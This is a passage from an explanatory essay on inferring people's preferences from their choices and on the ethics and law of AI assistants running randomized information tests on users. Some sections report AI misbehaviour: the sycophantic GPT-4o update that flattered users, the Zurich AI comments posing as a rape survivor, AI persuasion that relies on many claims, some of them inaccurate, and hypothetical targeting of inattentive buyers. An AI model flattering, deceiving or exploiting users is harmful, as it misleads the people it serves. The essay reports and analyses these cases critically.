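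Philosophers have looked for other ways to defend corrected preferences. In *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021), Johanna Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives the criticism if its defenders rethink its ethical basis. Thoma would count the preferences a person would reach by reasoning well, with good information, from what matters to her now. Sugden answers that what matters to a person may shift with context as much as her choice of snack does. *The Econ within or the Econ above* instead treats rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes, not as reasoning done by somebody inside her.

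Sugden would rather judge economic institutions by the opportunities they give people than measure welfare in this way. He argues that people would want opportunity from these institutions if they thought about their own interests as citizens. A 30-year-old choosing a pension, for example, can see that a larger one is better without knowing what she will want to buy at 80. By this standard, a ban on incandescent bulbs removes an option that people might want, whatever the estimate of their average marginal bias.

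In an information experiment, the dispute matters more for putting a dollar value on a mistake than for identifying one. A person who overlooks a $40 saving is much like the customer on the wrong energy tariff, and even Bernheim's critics could accept that she has made a mistake. But suppose fully attentive buyers would pay $30 extra for the efficient appliance if accurately told that it saves $40, and $45 extra if accurately told that the standard one wastes $40. If they would have paid $11.50 extra with no message, they had undervalued the appliance by between $18.50 and $33.50, and more data would not reduce this range to a single figure. The calculation for the lightbulb ban could have the same problem, because it depends mainly on how strongly 4 percent of buyers dislike compact fluorescents, and that may vary with how and where a researcher asks them.

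## How AI systems could run these tests on their users

Recommendation software and AI assistants learn about people mostly from what they click, watch and buy. Their designers therefore face the same problem as economists, with far more choice data but just as little direct evidence of why people chose as they did. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) call this an inversion problem because designers have to infer the mental state they care about, such as what a user would want on reflection, from behaviour.

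Kleinberg et al. imagine a smart pantry that orders food based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so before he had the pantry, he bought only small bags. He finishes every bag, so the pantry orders bigger ones. It predicts his eating very well, but he ends up eating more than he wants to. Another year of data on his snacks would improve the predictions without revealing that he regrets the large bags.

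Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States or another religion in India, even after the auditors allowed for how much the content interested the user. When the auditors asked users directly, users valued posts from these friends about as much as posts from friends of their own group. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends did not show this pattern, probably because people think harder about whom to befriend than about what to click. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Feed had apparently learned users' automatic reactions and treated them as preferences.

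### Inferring preferences, beliefs and impatience together

One response is to build the possible mistakes into the software. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience. For each combination, it calculates how likely the person's actions would be, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of that combination. It gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. Gabaix and Laibson derived the same formula for patient people with poor foresight, so the program could easily mistake poor foresight for impatience.

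In one example, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one that passes a doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have set out for a noodle shop on the longer route without knowing it was closed. The program gives some probability to both explanations, and more walks like this one might never show which is right. An experimenter could tell her beforehand that the noodle shop is closed. If she then takes the short route, she was probably mistaken before. If she still goes the long way, she is more likely to be avoiding the doughnuts, though she may just enjoy the walk.

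In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking the long route there. The program estimated a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café. A program that ignored impatience would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues compared their result with the judgements of 50 people, of whom 54 percent chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement between the judges and the program also doesn't show that either was right, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

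Other researchers have tried to separate people's goals only from their mistaken beliefs, not from other biases. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a person compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. She prefers the clip in which the robot moves left, away from the treasure, because she wrongly thinks that a robot that leaves the grid on the left comes back on the right. Some existing methods would infer that she wants the robot on the left. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a different model recovers her real goal, because it separately estimates what she wants and how well she expects things to go after the clip ends. But the proof assumes that she judges each clip by the whole future she imagines, with no extra weight on the present, so it doesn't cover present bias.

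### What no amount of behaviour can settle

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this process the planner, which includes all of a person's biases as well as her good sense. They prove that any set of preferences fits any behaviour if the observer can assume any planner. For example, a buyer who declines the appliance may want it but always do the opposite of what she wants.

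Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't reliably identify what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants whatever she does at each moment. Reversing both her preferences and her planner also hardly lengthens the description, so simplicity can't determine whether she wants a thing or its opposite. They argue, but do not prove, that any account of human biases that people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. Such an account would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

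Experiments do not overcome this result, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including after reading any message. An information treatment can supply only some of that knowledge. If she buys the appliance after learning that it saves $40, the observer can still claim that she hates saving money and always chooses badly.

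To reject that claim, the observer needs a normative assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about what people value or what counts as reasonable behaviour. In information experiments, the usual one is that informed choices are good evidence of what is better for people. With it, an observer can use a message to separate inattentive buyers from present-biased ones, but needs a further assumption to treat impatience as a mistake.

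### A test that an assistant could run

Suppose that a shopping assistant's users have agreed to take part in experiments. The assistant could combine the treatments in this way:

1. Ask each user what she thinks the appliance saves, and how sure she is.
2. Show a random half of users that it saves $40, in fixed wording and with a source that somebody has checked. Show the others an equally long message about something else, such as trends in appliance sales.
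3. Independently of step 2, let a random half pay the extra $20, with interest, when the savings arrive.
4. Record whether each user buys, and ask again what she thinks the appliance saves.
5. Ask once more several weeks later.
6. Multiply the probability of each explanation by how likely it made the user's answers and choices, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

As of October 2026, no AI company appears to have published results of such a test on its users. Companies often compare versions of a product on random groups of users, but usually to learn which version people use more, not why people choose as they do.

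Suppose an assistant applies step 6 to a hypothetical user, starting with a probability of 25 percent for each of the four explanations. The user first estimates the saving at $12. Suppose also that 90 percent of inattentive people and motivated believers would give such a low figure, but only 10 percent of the others, who know about the $40 saving and would do so only by mistake. The user then reads the message and buys. If motivated believers move halfway from their own estimate to the figure in the message, 59 percent of them would buy, compared with 88 percent of inattentive people and 30 percent of the others.

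A month later she again estimates the saving at $12. Suppose that by then 20 percent of inattentive people would have forgotten the figure, 60 percent of motivated believers would have returned to their old belief, and 10 percent of the others would slip again.

| What the assistant has seen | Inattention | Present bias | Motivated belief | Real dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
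| Her first estimate is $12 | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| She reads the message and buys | 57% | 2% | 38% | 2% |
| A month later her estimate is $12 again | 33% | under 1% | 66% | under 1% |

Her first estimate does more than her purchase to rule out explanations, and the follow-up changes which explanation is most likely. But the result depends on the assumed percentages. If 40 percent of inattentive people, rather than 20 percent, forget the figure within a month, inattention and motivated belief are almost equally likely.

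A designer would have to take such percentages from psychology, but Kleinberg et al. think the field cannot yet supply them. They point out that most psychological findings give the direction of an effect but not its size. The assistant also needs to leave some probability for unlisted explanations, such as an error in calculating what the saving is worth today. Otherwise the four probabilities will add up to 100 percent even if all four explanations are wrong.

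### How many choices it takes

To see how much an assistant could learn from choices alone, suppose it only has to decide whether an informed user is inattentive or present-biased, and starts with even odds. A purchase is 0.88/0.30, or about 2.9, times as likely if she is inattentive. A refusal is 0.70/0.12, or about 5.8, times as likely if she is present-biased. Inattentive users buy 88 percent of the time, so for them an average choice multiplies the odds of inattention by

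2.9^0.88 × (1/5.8)^0.12 ≈ 2.1.

On average, four such choices multiply the odds by about 19, which corresponds to a probability of 95 percent. About 60 percent of inattentive users would buy all four times, which gives odds of 74 to 1. Another 33 percent would buy three times out of four, which gives odds of only about 4 to 1.

Real choices are rarely this clear. The table shows, for several situations, the average number of choices needed to reach odds of 19 to 1.

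| What the assistant is trying to tell apart | Situation | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention and present bias, by stating a fact | The user reads and believes every message | 4 |
| Inattention and present bias, by stating a fact | She skips four messages in ten, and the assistant allows for this | 11 |
| Inattention and present bias, by stating a fact | She is inattentive but distrusts the source, and the assistant does not allow for this | 7, for the wrong explanation |
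| Present bias and real dislike, by deferring payment | The user notices the deferred price | 12 |

The third row is the most worrying. A user who closes only a quarter of the gap buys 47 percent of the time, and when the assistant compares the odds, that looks more like 30 percent than 88 percent. The assistant would then tend to grow more confident in its mistake with each further choice.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows how often this user would buy without the message. A user who was going to buy anyway would look like an inattentive user who had learned something. To measure that rate, the assistant would have to withhold the relevant fact in some of her decisions, so it would need more than four decisions.

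The assistant can't get four choices by repeating one message, because the information is new to the user only the first time. After she has learned about the $40, reading it again tests her memory or attention, not what she knew at the start. To study one person, the assistant would need a different fact for each decision, such as a refrigerator's electricity use, a printer's ink costs, a bank account's fees and a phone's repair costs. This assumes that she has the same problem in all four cases. Someone may overlook the price of ink, yet know about bank fees and keep putting off the switch to a better account.

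Testing may also change the user's behavior. If the first fact saves her money, she may read the next one more carefully. She may also stop looking things up herself because she expects the assistant to tell her.

Alternatively, the assistant could observe one decision from each of many users. With about 130 informed users and 130 uninformed ones, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in purchases from 30 to 47 percent. But, as in the earlier example of mixed buyers, it could not tell from such a rise whether each user has only one of the biases or every user has some of both.

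Group results can still serve as a starting point for judging one user. Suppose other evidence shows that 29 percent of users like her are inattentive and the rest are present-biased. The probability that she is inattentive rises to about 55 percent if she buys after reading the message and falls to about 7 percent if she refuses.

Kleinberg et al. recommend a similar approach, in which designers collect expensive data on a small sample and apply what they learn to similar people. The pantry's makers might find that 50-year-old owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. They could then adjust everyone's orders without interviewing everyone. An athlete who is trying to give up Doritos would get the wrong order, so owners would still need a way to correct their orders.

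### Does a stable choice reflect careful thought?

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) make a related proposal for AI advisers in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it about moral judgement, and use it to mean the choice a person would make if she carefully considered all the information available to her at the time.

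They want AI advisers to help people reach that choice instead of steering everyone in one direction. Their model is Save More Tomorrow, a retirement plan in which workers first discussed their finances with a consultant. A single default would have treated these workers alike, but after the meetings 28 percent raised their savings at once, 56 percent arranged to do so at their next pay rise, and 16 percent chose not to.

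To test whether such advice works, Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users additional information, new framings and even persuasive arguments. Users who stick with their decision are more likely to have reached reflective equilibrium. They call this measure "imperfect" and propose developing it further. The appliance buyers are an example of a case where it would go wrong.

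| Buyer | Likely response to more facts and arguments | What the test would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive, not yet informed | Changes her mind | Not yet a considered choice, which is correct |
| Present-biased and fully informed | Keeps declining | A considered choice, although she would have agreed to buy a month earlier |
| Motivated believer who rejects the evidence | Keeps declining | A considered choice, although it rests on a false belief |
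| Informed, with a real dislike | Keeps declining | A considered choice, which is correct |
| Informed and almost indifferent | May switch either way | Not yet a considered choice, although she has nothing left to learn |

Stability therefore rules out some kinds of inattention but can't separate present bias, entrenched motivated belief and real preference. The test would separate them better if researchers varied more than the wording. Deferring the payment would make the present-biased buyer's decision less stable, and asking about a stranger's home might show that the motivated believer knows more than she admits. They would then be running most of the experiments they need to identify each bias directly.

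An AI adviser also needs to measure how many people change their minds for no particular reason, as a few did in the comparison group of the lightbulb experiment. It could ask another random group to reconsider without new information, then subtract the share of that group who change their minds from the share who do so in the informed group.

A persuasive enough adviser will also change the minds of people who had already thought carefully, so some of the changes it produces will reflect its influence rather than a lack of thought beforehand.

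### When an AI delivers the facts

AI systems can change people's beliefs, including conspiracy beliefs, which according to influential theories resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence against each person's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier corrections may have failed because the evidence was not compelling enough or didn't address what people believed.

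If the correct level of belief was zero, these people closed about a fifth of the gap, which is an updating coefficient of roughly 0.2. With that coefficient, the appliance's share would rise only from 30 to 43 percent. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports that most participants still believed the theory, and that another researcher, Sutton, thinks the underlying needs remained.

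Strong evidence should persuade motivated believers too, so the people in this experiment may still have had a motive. However, the lasting effect suggests that they did not follow the pattern in Zimmermann's experiment, where the effect of unwelcome news faded within a month.

A conversation could also change beliefs through its politeness, its length or the authority of a machine. *Just the facts* describes a follow-up that varied such features across eight versions of the conversation, with 1,297 people. The effect survived most of the changes, and the researchers attribute it to the facts presented. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. For beliefs about health, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce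 health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are AI.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less able to persuade people to accept the consensus among economists when they thought it was politically biased. Users who distrust the company behind a shopping assistant could likewise be harder to persuade, and the assistant might misclassify their distrust as motivated belief.

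The opposite danger is that an AI message persuades people as well as informing them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems shifted people's opinions on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In a separate experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, an AI system raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

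The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. These correlations don't prove that extra claims persuade people whether or not they are true, because nobody randomized the number of claims separately from length and speed. But people were also poor at noticing false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt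 that their partner had made things up.

This makes it risky to treat an AI conversation as a pure nudge. Suppose an assistant tells buyers who dislike the appliance that it saves $40, which they already knew, and adds 30 remarks about its merits. If the remarks add $10 to the appliance's appeal and the assistant attributes the extra purchases to new information, it would conclude that about 41 percent of these buyers had overlooked the saving, when none had.

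The assistant could reduce the risk of persuading users by stating the fact in a single fixed sentence. To measure that risk, it could give one random group the sentence and another a full conversation, then compare their beliefs as well as their purchases. If both groups believe in the $40 saving but the conversation group buys more, something other than that belief caused the difference. The conversation may have persuaded people, or it may have helped them keep the saving in mind.

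Persuasion can also distort the follow-up survey. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If the effect of an assistant's message fades, the cause may therefore be persuasion wearing off, which would look much like motivated forgetting. Comparing the message with an equally persuasive one that contains welcome news would help distinguish the two.

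### When users' approval is the outcome

Randomized tests can also mislead designers who measure the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had looked good in automated evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

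OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it acknowledged can favour agreeable answers. It concluded that its changes had together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The mistake was to treat users' immediate approval as a sign of what was good for them, even though the comparison between versions may have measured that approval correctly. This is another case of the inversion problem. A motivated believer who thinks the efficient appliance saves only $11.50 may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that agrees with her and a thumbs-down to one that corrects her. Training on those ratings would teach the assistant not to correct her, so it could no longer reliably carry out the second step of the test, which requires it to state the $40 figure plainly even if she doesn't want to hear it.

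Designers could instead judge an assistant by whether users' beliefs become more accurate and whether users are still satisfied with their choices weeks later. Later satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because a buyer who never learns about a better option won't regret missing it.

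## Whether AI systems should run these tests on their users

Companies often change their products without measuring how the changes affect users. If a shopping assistant stops mentioning what appliances cost to run, some people will buy worse appliances, and the company may never know. A company can find out with an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on random groups of users. The test of an assistant's users described earlier is one kind of A/B test.

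### The case for testing

Pearson Education, which sells teaching software, ran an A/B test on mathematics and computer science students. Two versions of the software showed encouraging messages and a third showed none. Critics condemned the test when the press reported it, although nobody seems to have objected to the earlier software, which also had no encouraging messages. Few people would have objected if Pearson had added the messages for everyone, but Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) point out in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that this would have been a mistake, because the students who saw no messages attempted more problems.

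Michelle Meyer had already named this pattern the A/B illusion in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). People object to an experiment that compares two acceptable policies, though they would accept either policy if a company imposed it on everybody without testing it. Nobody consents in either case, and nobody in the experiment gets anything unacceptable, so Meyer finds the objection puzzling. In a talk with the same title as the 2019 paper, Meyer (2019) said that organisations with captive audiences, such as schools, businesses and health systems, often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

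The argument is stronger for AI systems that learn from behaviour, because a system that can't distinguish users' mistakes from their preferences will act on both. The smart pantry described earlier ordered bigger bags of Doritos for an owner who regretted eating them. A shopping assistant that records 70 percent of users declining the efficient appliance may stop showing it. If those users are inattentive, the assistant would be hiding an appliance that 88 percent of them would buy if they knew about the saving.

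### How far people object to experiments

Meyer and colleagues looked for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from catheters. Some participants read that he would print safety precautions on every doctor's badge, others read that he would hang posters in every treatment room, and a third group read that he would randomly assign patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average rating was 3.9 for the badges, 4.4 for the posters and 2.7 for the experiment. In a scenario about enrolling employees in retirement plans, 19 percent objected to each policy and 37 percent to the experiment.

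Healthcare workers showed the same pattern, and explaining what the director would do with the results made almost no difference. In another scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic would get one of two drugs depending on which doctor was free. People still objected more to a deliberate experiment, so dislike of random treatment wasn't the whole explanation. However, the effect was about 30 percent smaller than in a version where the drug didn't depend on which doctor was free, and it was weak in a second sample.

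Critics think these people were objecting to one of the policies. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, give the example of a randomly chosen dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 60 percent will object to the random dessert, even if none of them dislikes experiments. Each of Meyer and colleagues' participants had rated only one option, so the critics used new data to estimate the rating each person would have given their less favoured policy. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less favoured policies.

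Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. About 37 percent rated the experiment below both policies, and 24 percent objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Some people therefore object to an experiment even when they accept both policies. This objection is far from universal, since 37 percent of people ranked the experiment first among the three options, while 44 percent ranked it last.

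Attempts to extend the finding have had mixed results. In seven studies described in Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis found the effect when they repeated one original study exactly, but no general aversion in six variations. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the variations changed many things at once and that some of the measures in them did show the effect. It is therefore unclear why the results differed.

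People may also support an experiment that they don't find morally ideal. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) studied a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Thirty-nine percent of participants picked a randomized experiment as the most morally appropriate way to approach households. When other participants' choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose an experiment, as did 67 percent of a small group of policy-makers and practitioners. They could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them an extra reason to want good evidence.

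These studies asked people about experiments on other people, so they are poor evidence of how users would feel about an assistant that tested them, especially if it also tried to work out why each user made mistakes.

### What Facebook and the University of Zurich did

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest change was about one word in a thousand.

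When Facebook and researchers at Cornell University published the results in 2014, many people accused the company of manipulating users' moods. Facebook had treated acceptance of its terms of use as consent. The journal published an expression of concern about whether users had given informed consent and been able to opt out. It also noted that the usual American research rules did not apply to a private company. Facebook introduced an internal review process for research later that year.

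The University of Zurich's experiment involved outright deception. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people invite others to change their minds. They passed the accounts off as ordinary members, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, they first used an AI model to guess the other person's age, sex, politics and similar traits from earlier posts. The forum did not allow undisclosed AI comments.

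The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards. The moderators informed members in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. A university ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

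Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the famous corporate experiments caused outrage because they included policies that were objectionable in themselves. This fits the Zurich case well, since pretending to be a rape survivor would be wrong even if every reader saw the same comment. Facebook's case is less clear. The company already chose which posts people saw, and nobody expected a neutral selection. But a deliberate attempt to find out whether gloomier posts make people gloomier would probably trouble many users even without randomization. The appliance test avoids the worst features of both experiments because it needs no false statements or gloomy posts, but it could still repeat their failure to ask people first.

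### Consent

In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues analysed people's comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy. Meyer and colleagues see no reason why a company should need consent to give half its users version A and the other half version B if it needs none to give everyone either version.

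According to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, political scientists have run field experiments without consent since at least the 1920s, when one randomly assigned Chicago districts to receive information about registering to vote.

This is a good defence of comparing two messages, but a weaker one of the appliance test, which also estimates how likely each user is to have a motivated belief. A person can accept receiving either message and still object to the company inferring whether she is deceiving herself. Sending everyone the same message would not allow that inference, so the A/B illusion doesn't account for her objection.

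Asking for consent can spoil the test because a user who knows it is about running costs will look at running costs. An assistant could instead ask for general permission to vary some of its messages over the next year and explain each test afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining the experiment at the end when telling people in advance would spoil it. Medical researchers sometimes ask for consent after assigning people to treatments. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that most of the public considered this acceptable, although its example was a common food supplement and people might be less tolerant of riskier treatments.

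### Keeping a useful fact from the comparison group

Inattentive users in the appliance test's comparison group don't see the $40 figure and lose an average of about $9. This average includes those who buy the appliance anyway and those who would rightly decline it even if they knew the figure. If 29 percent of users are inattentive, a comparison group of 130 people loses about $350 in total. Leaving a million users uninformed, with the same share of inattentive users, would cost them about $2.7 million, so $350 may seem a small price for discovering the problem.

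But the company could tell everyone about the saving. If the saving is certain and takes one sentence to state, the comparison group loses $350 so that the company can learn why people had neglected it. That knowledge may be worth having, but the comparison group should first agree to bear the loss.

Withholding a message is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, as with Pearson's encouragement. When a message clearly helps, researchers can compare two ways of presenting it, or show it to everyone and randomize when people pay. They should not withhold information that protects someone from serious harm, such as a recall notice for an appliance that catches fire.

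### The wish not to know

A message that users cannot decline may take away a belief they have good reason to keep. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to find out whether they have inherited it. An assistant could infer a user's risk from a conversation about their father, but telling a random half of such users about their risk would be indefensible.

Few people care much about the running costs of an appliance, and many of Serra-Garcia and Szech's participants accepted information they had been avoiding when offered a few cents. A weak wish not to know may not outweigh a $40 saving, but the assistant can't tell in advance which users feel only a weak one.

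An AI system could ask users which subjects they would rather not hear about and leave those out of its tests. This would exclude some of the motivated believers the tests are meant to find, so the results would understate how common motivated belief is. That seems acceptable, since an accurate count would require telling people things they had asked not to know.

### The company's interest in the result

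Suppose the company that owns the assistant earns a commission on each efficient appliance sold. If the test finds inattention, the company can justify repeating a message that increases sales. If it finds present bias, the company can offer credit and collect interest. But the company has nothing to sell to users who simply dislike the appliance.

A company whose AI system runs these tests can get profitable results without falsifying anything, because it decides which facts to test. It may test the message that a new appliance saves $40 and never test the message that the user's old one will probably last another five years. Both messages may be true, but even a careful experiment on the first would not show how users respond to the second.

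A test that records users' beliefs and later satisfaction, as well as sales, could show that a profitable message leaves users worse off. Outsiders benefit only if they learn about unwelcome results, and the reaction to Facebook's study gave companies a reason to keep quiet. Meyer and colleagues warn that decision-makers who expect objections may experiment in secret, or skip the experiment and impose an untested policy.

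### Knowing who can be exploited

A seller could use a test that shows which users overlook costs to decide whom to overcharge. Suppose a warranty costs $20 and is worth $10 to its buyer. Under the purchase formula used throughout for the appliance, 27 percent of people who notice the full price would buy it. If the seller instead charges $5 now and $15 later, a user who notices only 29 percent of later charges acts as if the warranty cost $9.35, and her chance of buying it rises to 52 percent.

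The seller could show everyone the split price without running any diagnostic test, and ordinary A/B tests of sales would soon show that it works, but attentive customers would complain and some would leave. A seller who knows which users are inattentive can show the split price only to them, so the people most likely to object never see it. An assistant that has classified a user from her purchases of appliances and printer ink can also reuse the diagnosis when she shops for insurance or loans.

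The same information would let the assistant warn her about the $15 fee. Refusing to test would protect her from a company that wants to exploit the results, but it would also prevent a well-meaning company from giving her such help. A company can avoid much of the risk of exploitation by using the test only to choose one message for everybody and deleting the estimates for individuals. It could then no longer personalise its help, but it would still learn whether a plain statement of running costs improves people's choices.

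### What the law requires

The main American rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that federal agencies carry out or fund. They generally don't cover a company that pays for tests on its own customers, though other rules may, such as those for medical products. The Common Rule also covers only investigations meant to produce generalizable knowledge. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals often classify projects like the safety-checklist study as quality improvement, which exempts them from ethics review and consent. Even when the Common Rule applies, an ethics board may waive consent for research that carries minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver.

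In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies, as well as universities, to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, which must be specific, informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Another is the company's legitimate interests, if users' rights don't outweigh them. The GDPR defines profiling to include automated predictions of a person's preferences, interests or behaviour, so estimating whether a user is inattentive or present-biased almost certainly counts. Users can object to profiling based on legitimate interests, and they have an absolute right to stop profiling for direct marketing. Inferences about health or political opinions face stricter rules and usually need explicit consent.

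Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

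An accurate sentence about a $40 saving would not break either prohibition. Selling overpriced warranties to inattentive users might not break the second, because inattention and impatience are not on its list of vulnerabilities and a loss of $10 is hardly significant harm. The AI Act therefore gives ordinary adults little protection against many small losses.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act might do more. The European Commission published it on 11 November 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council must still consider it, according to National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for the largest violations. Article 10 would generally prohibit dark patterns, which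 techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act* describes as practices designed to trick or manipulate consumers into a choice. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would also ban prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to harm people the seller knows with reasonable certainty to be minors or vulnerable.

Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal bars sellers from omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. The existing directive already has rules on misleading omissions. A retailer's assistant that withholds the $40 saving from half its customers might therefore break consumer law, depending on whether running costs count as material for that product. An independent research group that sells nothing would face less risk.

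Under the other rule, authorities would judge a practice that mainly affects vulnerable people by its effect on an average member of that group, if the seller could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability. A company that has tested its users can foresee many vulnerabilities. Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that judges and authorities could also demand information about how an online practice affects consumers' behaviour, which might include test results. The rule and the power to demand information make it riskier for companies to exploit test results, but may also encourage them not to test. According to techUK, the proposal would not oblige sellers to process additional personal data to learn whom they should not target.

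The United States has no general federal law requiring consent for commercial A/B tests, although it prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. The DETOUR Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2023, would have required the largest online platforms to obtain informed consent for behavioural experiments on users and to set up independent review boards. Congress did not pass any version.

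### Safer designs and what they cost

Each of these designs answers some of the objections, usually at the price of weaker evidence.

| Design | What it does for users | What the evidence loses |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in panel | Only people who have agreed take part | Volunteers may be unusually attentive or trusting |
| Telling the comparison group after they choose | Users can still change their minds | No uninformed group is left for the follow-up survey |
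| Outside review | People with no stake in sales can stop a harmful test | Some time, and any treatments that reviewers reject |
| No use of results for sales | Sellers cannot target people's weaknesses | Nothing directly, but companies have less reason to pay for tests |
| Tests that users run on themselves | Each user decides who sees her results | There are few choices to observe, and the user knows about the test |

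An opt-in panel is usually large enough, but its estimates are less accurate for users as a whole. If 5 percent of a million users join, the panel has 50,000 members, far more than the appliance test needs. But suppose 29 percent of all users are inattentive, compared with only 15 percent of the panel. The message would then raise purchases from 30 to 39 percent among panel members, but from 30 to 47 percent among all users. Researchers can adjust for differences in age or income, but not for unmeasured differences in attentiveness. *Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research* found that online volunteers were not much less representative than people paid to take part online, but the paid participants had also chosen to join a study.

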